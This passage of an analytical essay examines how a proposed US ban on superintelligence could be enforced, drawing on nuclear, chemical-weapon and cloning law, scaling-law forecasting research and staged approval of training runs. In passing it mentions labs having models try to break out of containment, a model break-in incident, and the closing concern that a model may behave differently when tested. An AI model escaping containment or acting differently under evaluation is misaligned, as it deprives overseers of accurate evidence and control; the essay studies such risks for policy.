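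The claim is closer to the truth for some related crimes. Another federal statute sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power. The part of the Atomic Energy Act reproduced on govinfo, the government's publishing site, sets a normal maximum of ten years for wilfully breaking certain rules on nuclear material and licences.

Courts rarely have to decide whether an unfinished device would work as an atomic weapon, because other rules already restrict the materials needed to build one. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and civilians need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold either. Inspectors can measure enrichment, which is 5% or less in the uranium most power reactors use and typically about 90% in weapons. Regulators can therefore control the material without proving what anybody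 meant to build.

The ban also makes it possible to charge someone who has no material. In 2010, prosecutors accused Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, of offering to help Venezuela develop a nuclear weapon. He had been dealing with an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to lesser charges and was sentenced to five years in prison. His intentions were fairly easy to prove because he had put his plans in writing, and a nuclear weapons plan has few other uses. Intent would be harder to prove from a plan to train a larger general-purpose model, because such a plan could serve many purposes.

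### Explosions too small to detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define "nuclear explosion". During the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests but disagreed about how small. The United States suggested a limit equivalent to a few pounds of TNT, and France wanted a much higher one. They eventually agreed to allow no yield at all, but didn't write that into the treaty either.

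The United States interprets "zero yield" as a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In such a reaction, each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. If *k* is that average and *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of atoms that split at the start, the number splitting after *n* steps is

$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

When *k* is 0.9, the number falls to about 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps. When *k* is 1.1, it grows to about 117 times its starting value. A small difference in *k* around 1 therefore determines whether a reaction dies out or grows, and physicists can see this without agreeing on a definition of "explosion".

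Proving which side of the line a test was on is much harder. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but an underground test with the force of a few kilograms of TNT may leave no signal that a distant station can identify. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. International inspectors could not visit the site because the treaty provides for inspections only after it enters into force. Several countries must still ratify it before that happens, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

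Governments can argue over an undefined term for decades because no one's imprisonment depends on the answer, but a criminal court has to reach a verdict. The zero-yield line resembles Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining AI progress in that both depend on whether a number exceeds 1. A physicist with access to the test can measure the neutrons, but economists can only estimate the AI figure.

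### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The drafters could not simply ban poisonous substances, because some also have peaceful uses. Water companies disinfect with chlorine and factories make plastics from phosgene, and armies used both chemicals as weapons in the First World War.

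The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which makes it harder to lie about the purpose. In the 1980s, before the convention existed, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is used to dye textiles and to make mustard gas. He said he believed it was for textiles. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, partly because Iraq's textile industry could not have needed so much.

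The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a chemical can be illegal as a weapon even if nobody has reviewed or listed it in advance. The convention does have three schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and international inspectors can check, with the strictest limits on substances such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. The Novichok family of nerve agents was not on any schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the agent was still a chemical weapon because of its purpose. Governments added the family to the schedules in 2020.

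The criterion is weakest for common chemicals before anyone misuses them. Syria could legally keep chlorine, and inspectors could not have treated every cylinder as a weapon. They concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people, but they could make that finding only after the attack.

A similar rule could work for some of the precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would allow a security company to build a model that finds software flaws for defence, but forbid a criminal group from having the same model. The amount of computing or the choice of training data might serve as evidence of purpose, as the quantity of thiodiglycol did. But the rule would miss most of the danger from superintelligence itself, because the bill's supporters fear losing control of a system built for peaceful purposes, such as curing diseases or making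 money.

### Human reproductive cloning

In November 2001 England's High Court ruled that Britain's law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. The law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but cloning puts the nucleus of an ordinary cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Less than three weeks after the ruling, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation", with up to ten years in prison. Higher courts later disagreed with the ruling.

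The cloning offence is complete when somebody places the embryo in the womb, a single physical act that a doctor can hardly perform by accident. It does not depend on the birth of a clone or on how similar the child would be to the donor. Australia's ban, passed in 2002, explicitly rules out the defence that the embryo did not survive, or even that it could not have survived.

Laws of this type can be written without predicting a result, but they can forbid good results along with bad ones. British law now bans placing any embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo". The original definition of that term excluded a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In 2015, Parliament made an exception for the treatment and required the fertility regulator to approve each case. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births following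 the treatment.

The bans seem to have held, since nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned person. That may be due more to the difficulty of cloning and the lack of demand than to the law, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Later that year another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. China had no specific crime for this, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China has since passed a law that again prohibits a clinical act, making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

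British law lets licensed scientists create cloned embryos for research but forbids implanting them in a womb. The equivalent for AI would be to allow training and ban deployment. But unlike an embryo in a dish, which cannot develop into a child, a model can do harm before deployment, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Which of these features AI has

Each precedent gives officials something to examine besides the feared result. AI has a counterpart for each, though some are much weaker than others.

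| Feature | Precedent | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical marker | A chain reaction; an embryo placed in a womb | The start of a training run; the number of operations | Does not identify the abilities a model will have |
| Listed material | Enriched uranium; scheduled chemicals | Advanced chips; the weights of named models | Chips have many harmless uses, and a new model is not on the list |
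| Declared purpose | Chemical weapons | A developer's plans and training data | A dangerous ability can arise without anyone wanting it |
| Review board | Pathogen research | The department and advisory board in the Sanders–Casar bill | Experts may not agree on what a training run will produce |

Of the possible counterparts to implanting a cloned embryo, the physical act of training a model is the easiest to prove, because training runs leave records on computing clusters. But implanting a cloned embryo has essentially one purpose, while thousands of organisations train models for ordinary reasons. A criminal law that prohibited training would therefore need a size limit or another condition.

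Lists work best when the dangerous things don't change. Sarin has the same structure in every laboratory, so inspectors can recognise it. A government could list the weights of a particular model once testers had shown it was dangerous, but a little more training would change the weights and leave most of the model's abilities intact. The list would need a rule for modified versions, much like the one on drug analogues. It also couldn't include a model that nobody had trained yet.

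Declared purpose may be useful against AI companies because several have said openly that they want to build superintelligence. Prosecutors seldom get such clear statements from people developing chemical weapons. But a company could delete the word "superintelligence" from its website and continue the same training runs. A rule based on purpose therefore needs something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of types and quantities, and nobody has established which amounts of computing or data are consistent with a harmless purpose.

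A review board is the easiest feature to copy, since Congress can create one by passing a law. Developers already share frontier models with the government before public release through a voluntary process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But that process reviews models after they are built, whereas a pathogen board can reject an experiment before it begins. The U.S. government's 2026 policy also requires the pathogen board's members to have no conflicts of interest, which would be a problem for an AI board because many of the people who know most about frontier training work for the companies or own shares in them.

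The board would also need evidence for its predictions. A virologist who expects serial passage to make a flu virus more transmissible can cite the ferret experiments and mutations known to help the virus infect human cells. For AI, the available evidence is the abilities of earlier models and how they improved with more computing power. To apply the "reasonably anticipated" test to a training run, the board would have to decide whether that evidence shows a non-trivial chance of a particular prohibited ability, rather than just a generally better model.

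## Forecasting a model's capabilities before training starts

A board that had to approve or refuse a training run would need to predict what the finished model could do. Developers already make such predictions, because the largest runs cost too much to start without them. Some of their forecasts are very accurate, but they are best at forecasting the model's training loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rather than the capabilities a legislator would want to ban.

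### What a developer knows before a run

Before a large training run starts, the developer has chosen how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it will learn from. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a little over half the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply. The developer also knows the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and the rough make-up of the data, but may not have decided on the post-training yet.

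The best evidence comes from a series of smaller models, each trained with more computing power than the last. The developer extends the trend in their results to the planned run. The usual measure is loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is low when it gives the actual next token a high probability.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls along a regular curve as models and training grow. Such a curve is known as a scaling law. The most widely used version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

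$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Researchers estimate *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β from finished training runs.

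Even this law took researchers some time to get right. Kaplan's team had concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data, and early language models were trained on too little data as a result. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the law holds in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after an unusually thorough search for good training settings. They needed to try 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate curve; 4 or 16 were too few. A regulator who received only the finished graph could not tell whether the developer had searched thoroughly enough.

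### Why a predictable loss is not a predictable ability

Using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the predicted loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens is about 1.94. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers it to about 1.86. A developer can be fairly confident of the lower figure and still have no idea whether the larger model could break into a bank's network.

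*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies where predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. To score a question, a tester takes the probability the model gives the correct answer, compares it with the probabilities of the wrong answers offered, and records only whether the correct answer ranked first.

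On one set of science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer rose closely in line with the amount of computing used for about 90% of the questions. Measuring that probability relative to those of the wrong answers reduced the share to about 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the link with computing further.

Test scores are hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong one 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer also has to predict how the model's mistakes will change, and a break-in can go wrong in far more ways than a question with four answers.

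### The GPT-4 forecast and the dispute over emergence

The best-known successful forecast of an ability appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code, using the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where *C* is training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. It fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the prediction was very close.

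OpenAI then predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, based on models that used at most a thousandth of its computing power. It registered these predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast for one group was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

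OpenAI could extrapolate only from problems that its smaller models solved at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero leaves no trend to extend. A ban would depend on problems like the ones OpenAI left out, since a prohibited ability may well be one that no smaller model has shown.

Forecasting was harder for people outside the lab. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT* reviews one outside forecast, which used an estimate of GPT-4's loss to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, making about a third fewer mistakes than predicted.

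Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Critics replied that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only for completing all of them. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 35%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like almost no progress followed by a leap if researchers scored only whole tasks.

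The critics were probably right about many tasks, but this helps a legislator less than a researcher. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so the law would have to use the pass-or-fail measure, on which scores jump. A developer could still forecast success from the steps, if it knew the steps and how they combined. Smoother scoring doesn't always help either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that giving partial credit for probability did not make multiple-choice results predictable again. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still has a section on whether emergent abilities exist.

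### Forecasts from many models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models to avoid the cost of training their own series. They found that a few underlying factors account for performance across many tests, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they convert computing power into those factors. With this method, they found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. The method requires test results from a model family before it can be used on that family's larger members, so it works badly for a developer trying something new.

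Lourie, Hu and Cho were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). In the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no clear trend, or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Results on a set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that better methods may overcome these problems.

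In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) predicted test scores directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. They reported that, with a fixed ratio of data to parameters, a simple formula described accuracy on several popular tests and extrapolated better than the two-step method. They checked it on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Training such a model takes at most about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, nearly 300 times below the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities.

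In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well a model with 12 billion parameters would solve school maths problems, using only models trained with less compute. Their forecasts based on compute became reliable when the largest of these models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When the target got 10,000 attempts at each problem, they needed a model trained with about a thirtieth of its compute, and the remaining error was larger. Intrusion is more like this harder case, since an attacker can keep trying.

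These were old, small models, and OpenAI had reported successful forecasts across larger gaps in compute. But if the same limit applied at the frontier, a developer planning a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would first need to train a model with about 10<sup>25</sup>. That run would itself be large enough to fall under the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones. Some methods predicted test scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted general ability, measured by either a rating based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers or the main factor common to several benchmarks, and used that to predict the test score.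 The table gives the average error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor in benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method based its forecasts on a model's release date, which may reflect better training techniques as well as more computing. But it would be of little use to a regulator reviewing an application, because every model due out in the same month would get the same forecast. The researchers also warn that they had few frontier models and that some of their test periods covered only two months.

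*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful recent study for a regulator. It estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of computing power after post-training. Using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026, mostly with open weights, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period still worked well in the next. On the hardest maths problems, though, the attainable score kept rising, from 3% to 94% over the study period for models with 13 billion parameters.

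### When the forecast is 50%

A simple version of such a curve shows how much an error matters. Let *x* be the logarithm of training compute to base 10, so that *x* rises by 1 when computing rises tenfold. Let the score *s* follow a logistic curve with a slope of 4:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-m)}}$$

The midpoint *m* is the amount of computing, on the same scale, at which the model scores 50%. A developer that plans a run at its estimate of *m* therefore forecasts a score of 50%. If the true midpoint is half a unit higher, the exponent becomes 2 and the model scores 12%, and if it is half a unit lower, the model scores 88%. An error of half a unit means the developer misjudged the necessary computing by a factor of about 3.2.

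An error that large would not be surprising. On this curve, a rise from 3% to 94%, like the one in hard maths, equals the effect of about 36 times as much computing. Part of the actual rise probably came from more computing, since a newer model with the same number of parameters has often been trained on more data. But a developer who relied on the earlier results would still have badly underestimated what a model with that many parameters could do.

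Suppose a statute forbids any score above 80%. A regulator guarding against a forecasting error of half a unit would have to refuse every run forecast to score above 35%. To avoid charging an innocent developer because of the same error, a prosecutor would need a forecast of at least 97%. Runs with forecasts between 35% and 97% span a tenfold range of compute, and nobody could say beforehand whether the resulting models would be legal.

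A forecast like this could hardly support a prison sentence by itself, and it could not reliably clear a developer either. It would work better as a reason to examine the training run more closely. Under the "reasonably anticipated" test from pathogen research, a forecast score of 50% would probably be enough to send the run to a review board, because an actual score above 80% is well within the forecast's range of error.

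*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that security measures should depend mainly on capabilities models have demonstrated, but that governments should prepare as if the shorter plausible timelines were correct. Building a testing programme too early does much less harm than facing a dangerous model without one.

A law could also require developers to register their forecasts before each large run, as OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to do. The forecasts would then be evidence of what executives knew. An executive whose staff had forecast a 40% chance of a prohibited result would find it hard to deny knowing about the risk. This would tempt companies to forecast low or write vaguely. The regulator could compare each company's past forecasts with its finished models and demand a wider margin from those that repeatedly forecast too low.

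Forecasting a model's capabilities before training would require better records than the public has now. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, found that few records connect a system's computing to its capabilities, and that scores from different versions of a benchmark are not always comparable.

Forecasting gets easier once a run is under way. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used scores from earlier in the same run to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard logistic method. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes small models in which one internal pattern appeared shortly before the ability to copy repeated sequences. But when Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters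 the first fifth of 682 real training runs, no method reliably identified the runs that would fail.

### What a forecast of the run leaves out

A prediction based on the planned pretraining run covers only the first stage of a model's development. This mattered less in 2023, since OpenAI found that post-training had hardly changed GPT-4's exam results. By 2026, how much it mattered depended on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were close to the post-trained limit on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A forecast based only on pretraining would miss much of the improvement in reasoning, which is probably closer than knowledge to what legislators fear.

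Developers can forecast some of the gains from post-training. In reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, a model tries tasks and a program rewards its successes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) extrapolated the early part of one such run to 100,000 hours of chip time, and the run's actual performance closely matched the forecast. But some methods levelled off at higher performance than others, and some that looked better in small experiments did worse in large ones. A forecast made before the developer has chosen a method could therefore be badly wrong.

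Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested pre-trained models before post-training by asking them to tell good answers from flawed ones. The results had a correlation of more than 90% with performance after post-training. Some smaller models beat larger ones, which a forecast based on size would have missed. The method requires a pre-trained model, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether pre-training should start.

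Scaffolds can make as much difference as a new generation of models. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold reached 62.2% with the same model. They therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was not far off. But a regulator who relied on the lower one would have greatly underestimated the best systems.

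The forecast also leaves out how much computing people will spend on using the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Over 300 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

or about 95%. An attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, so the failures cost little except time and money. People can also combine models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compares 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and finds that using several samples and several models can greatly outperform a single model answering once. A licence for one training run cannot take account of what its model might do alongside somebody else's.

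### Why nobody can build a universal test

A legislator who found forecasts too uncertain might ask for mathematical proof instead. According to a well-known argument from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all, no general procedure could provide such proof. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used this mainly to argue that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Their 2021 journal version also applies it to recognising one.

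The argument relies on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish their work and stop, while others run for ever, and no procedure can correctly tell which will happen for every possible program. Applied to superintelligence, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that can look at any program and correctly decide whether it is superintelligent.
2. Take any ordinary program *P*. Write a new program that runs *P* out of sight and, if *P* ever stops, starts a known superintelligence.
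3. The new program behaves superintelligently if *P* stops, and does nothing interesting if *P* runs for ever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *P* stops. Since no procedure can do that for every *P*, the checker cannot exist.

The logic is sound, provided that a superintelligent program is possible. But it rules out only a checker that is right about every program anyone could write, so it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, anyone can prove that a program which adds two numbers and prints the answer is not superintelligent.

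Regulators can also refuse any system they cannot verify, so they don't need a checker that can judge everything. Linux does this with small programs that users want to run in its core. A verifier rejects any program it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones. Turing's result would not rule out a licensing rule that worked the same way, though the rule would sometimes reject a harmless system.

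Today's AI models also differ from the programs in the argument because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If the length of its answers is limited, it always stops. A tester could in principle try every possible prompt, but with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10<sup>5000</sup> prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no one could ever finish. The difficulty for a court is therefore the amount of testing required, more than any limit of logic.

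Before training, a model has no weights, so any proof about its capabilities must hold for every possible set of weights. Such a proof may be enough for a restricted system. For example, a program that can only label medical scans "tumour" or "no tumour" cannot write malicious code, whatever its weights. A general-purpose chatbot's architecture alone gives no comparable guarantee, because the chatbot can output any text.

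### Provably safe design

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that developers be required to prove that any AGI they build meets requirements people have specified. They argue that nothing else can guarantee control. The AI would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof, so people would not have to understand how the AI reaches its decisions. They expect AI to make such proofs easier to produce, by getting better at proving theorems and by helping people understand what goes on inside models.

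*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI and superintelligence, also describes formal verification as a way to bring failures close to zero. It says this might require architectures quite different from today's, and suggests that limits on computing would help by making more transparent designs competitive. A developer who wanted to train a conventional model next month could not use formal verification to get approval.

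Others doubt that it will ever work for general systems. Roman Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects objections from researchers including Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who wrote a piece called *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. One difficulty is writing the requirement, because nobody has defined harming people or disempowering humanity as exactly as a mathematician can define a list being in order. A proof about actions in the world also depends on a description of the world. If that description leaves out a badly protected hospital network, the proof can be valid and the action can still do damage.

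Scale is another problem. Programmers have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years, and the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. A frontier model has vastly more parameters than seL4 has lines, and no programmer wrote them for a documented purpose. AI may shorten the work a great deal, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope, but the definition of harm is still missing, and somebody would have to decide whether to accept one that AI supplied.

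A proof of safe behaviour would also not satisfy a capability prohibition. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system with a prohibited capability would still be illegal even if a proof checker limited it to provably safe actions. Someone who stole the weights could run them without the checker and use the full capability. To comply with the bill, the developer would have to prove that the model itself lacks the capability.

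## Staged approval and proof that a capability is absent

A regulator cannot use forecasts to approve a large training run in advance, but it could approve the run in steps, letting the developer continue only while the results look acceptable. OpenAI imposed something like this on itself in August 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, and with early evidence that Astra might reach the highest cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework, the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time for smaller training runs and evaluations, to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI says many other Astra jobs stayed paused until they met a stricter security standard.

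An evaluator can also approve the next small step instead of a whole programme. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or uncontrolled self-replication. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether this conclusion still held. It saw no risky change in the architecture or training incentives. It also estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. A radically different model would have needed a new assessment.

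### From plan to release

A statute could turn this practice into a sequence of five steps.

| Step | What the developer shows | What stops the work | Has the developer already made a banned system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Design, data, computing budget, forecast and proposed tests | A forecast too close to the prohibited level | No |
| Small run | Results from scaled-down models | Results well above the forecast | Only if a small model already has the ability |
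| Checkpoints in the main run | Tests on saved copies of the weights | A score above an agreed limit | Possibly, at some point since the last checkpoint |
| Final test | Tests after post-training, with the best scaffold available | Any sign of the ability | Yes, if the ability is there |
| Release | Monitoring of how people use the model | A new technique that brings out the ability | Yes, and its users may possess one too |

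The Sanders–Casar bill includes the first and last steps of this sequence, a plan before development and final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The middle steps matter most because evidence about the actual model arrives during them.

The more often testers check a model during training, the closer the developer can safely get to the legal limit. Suppose the law bans scores above 80%. On the illustrative curve used for forecasts in the previous section, doubling the computing takes a model from about 55% to 80%. If testers check the model only after each doubling, the developer has to stop at 55% to be sure of staying legal. If they check after every 10% increase in computing, the developer can continue to about 77%. But each check takes time and money. A partly trained model usually can't follow instructions, so testers have to give a copy some quick post-training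 before they can learn much from it. This probably brings out less ability than the final post-training will.

A stop rule can also apply between checkpoints. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule responds to behaviour, which monitoring can detect as it happens, but a new ability can develop for weeks without producing an alert.

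Staged approval also requires someone to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a series of capability thresholds and would require developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

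OpenAI currently defines its stages by who has access to the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them as research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. At the research stage, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. The July incident began during testing, so the early stages need the strongest containment.

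### When the ban is already broken

Suppose a training run passes its seventh checkpoint and fails its eighth because the model gained the prohibited capability in between. The developer has now developed a banned system and possesses it. Under a flat ban on development, it has broken the law even though it did everything the regulator asked, and the staged approval process has only recorded the violation.

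The developer would have some protection in an American court under *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they had a right to refuse. But a developer would be unwise to rely on that case, because permission to run a computation until a set date does not assure the developer that the resulting model will be legal.

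A better statute would include a safe harbour, so that a developer who follows the approved plan, stops at a failed checkpoint, reports the result and then secures or destroys the weights would commit no offence. The 2026 policy on pathogen research has a similar rule for unexpected results, which requires notice to the agency within 24 hours. The crime would be to continue past a failed checkpoint or to skip one. A prosecutor could prove either from the cluster's records, without asking a jury to decide what the model could do.

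A drawback of the safe harbour is that banned systems would sometimes exist legally for a few days. Developers would also have an incentive to propose easy tests, so the regulator would have to choose the tests itself.

Some abilities and failures will also get past every check before deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks, in which staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. A staged scheme is meant to find and fix problems this way. But if a law counted internal use as deployment and had no safe harbour, a company that found a banned ability in such a trial would have produced evidence against itself, and might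 look less carefully next time.

### Who has to prove what

The evidence about AI capabilities is often so poor that whoever carries the burden of proof will lose. In a criminal trial, the government carries it. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof of every element beyond reasonable doubt, so if nobody can measure a model properly, its developer is acquitted. In a licensing system, the applicant has to persuade the regulator, so the same uncertainty leads to a refusal.

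Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as he says companies already do with medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. He considers "safe" too vague to be a legal requirement, so he would start with proofs that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed one of these red lines would come off the market immediately. Every copy of an open model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Russell does not claim that meeting these conditions makes a system harmless, but he expects the rule to push developers to research how to make AI predictable.

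The obvious objection is that nobody can supply such proofs. No developer can guarantee that a general chatbot will never defame anyone, so a strict version of the rule would take every chatbot off the market. Russell could reply that a company that can't show its reactor is safe doesn't get to run it. That is fair for reactors, but regulators approve medicines on the basis of trials with known error rates, and often despite known side effects. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with other members of a council on AI, is more flexible, calling formal proof the gold standard but accepting that other approaches are possible. It also concedes that some red lines are hard to define. Whether a model has given effective advice on a weapon, for example, depends on what the user already knew and intended.

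Critics can also object that the developer would produce the evidence in its own favour. Drug companies do this too, and regulators respond by setting rules for the trials and demanding the data. But patients in a drug trial have no reason to hide a side effect, whereas an AI model may behave differently when someone is testing it.

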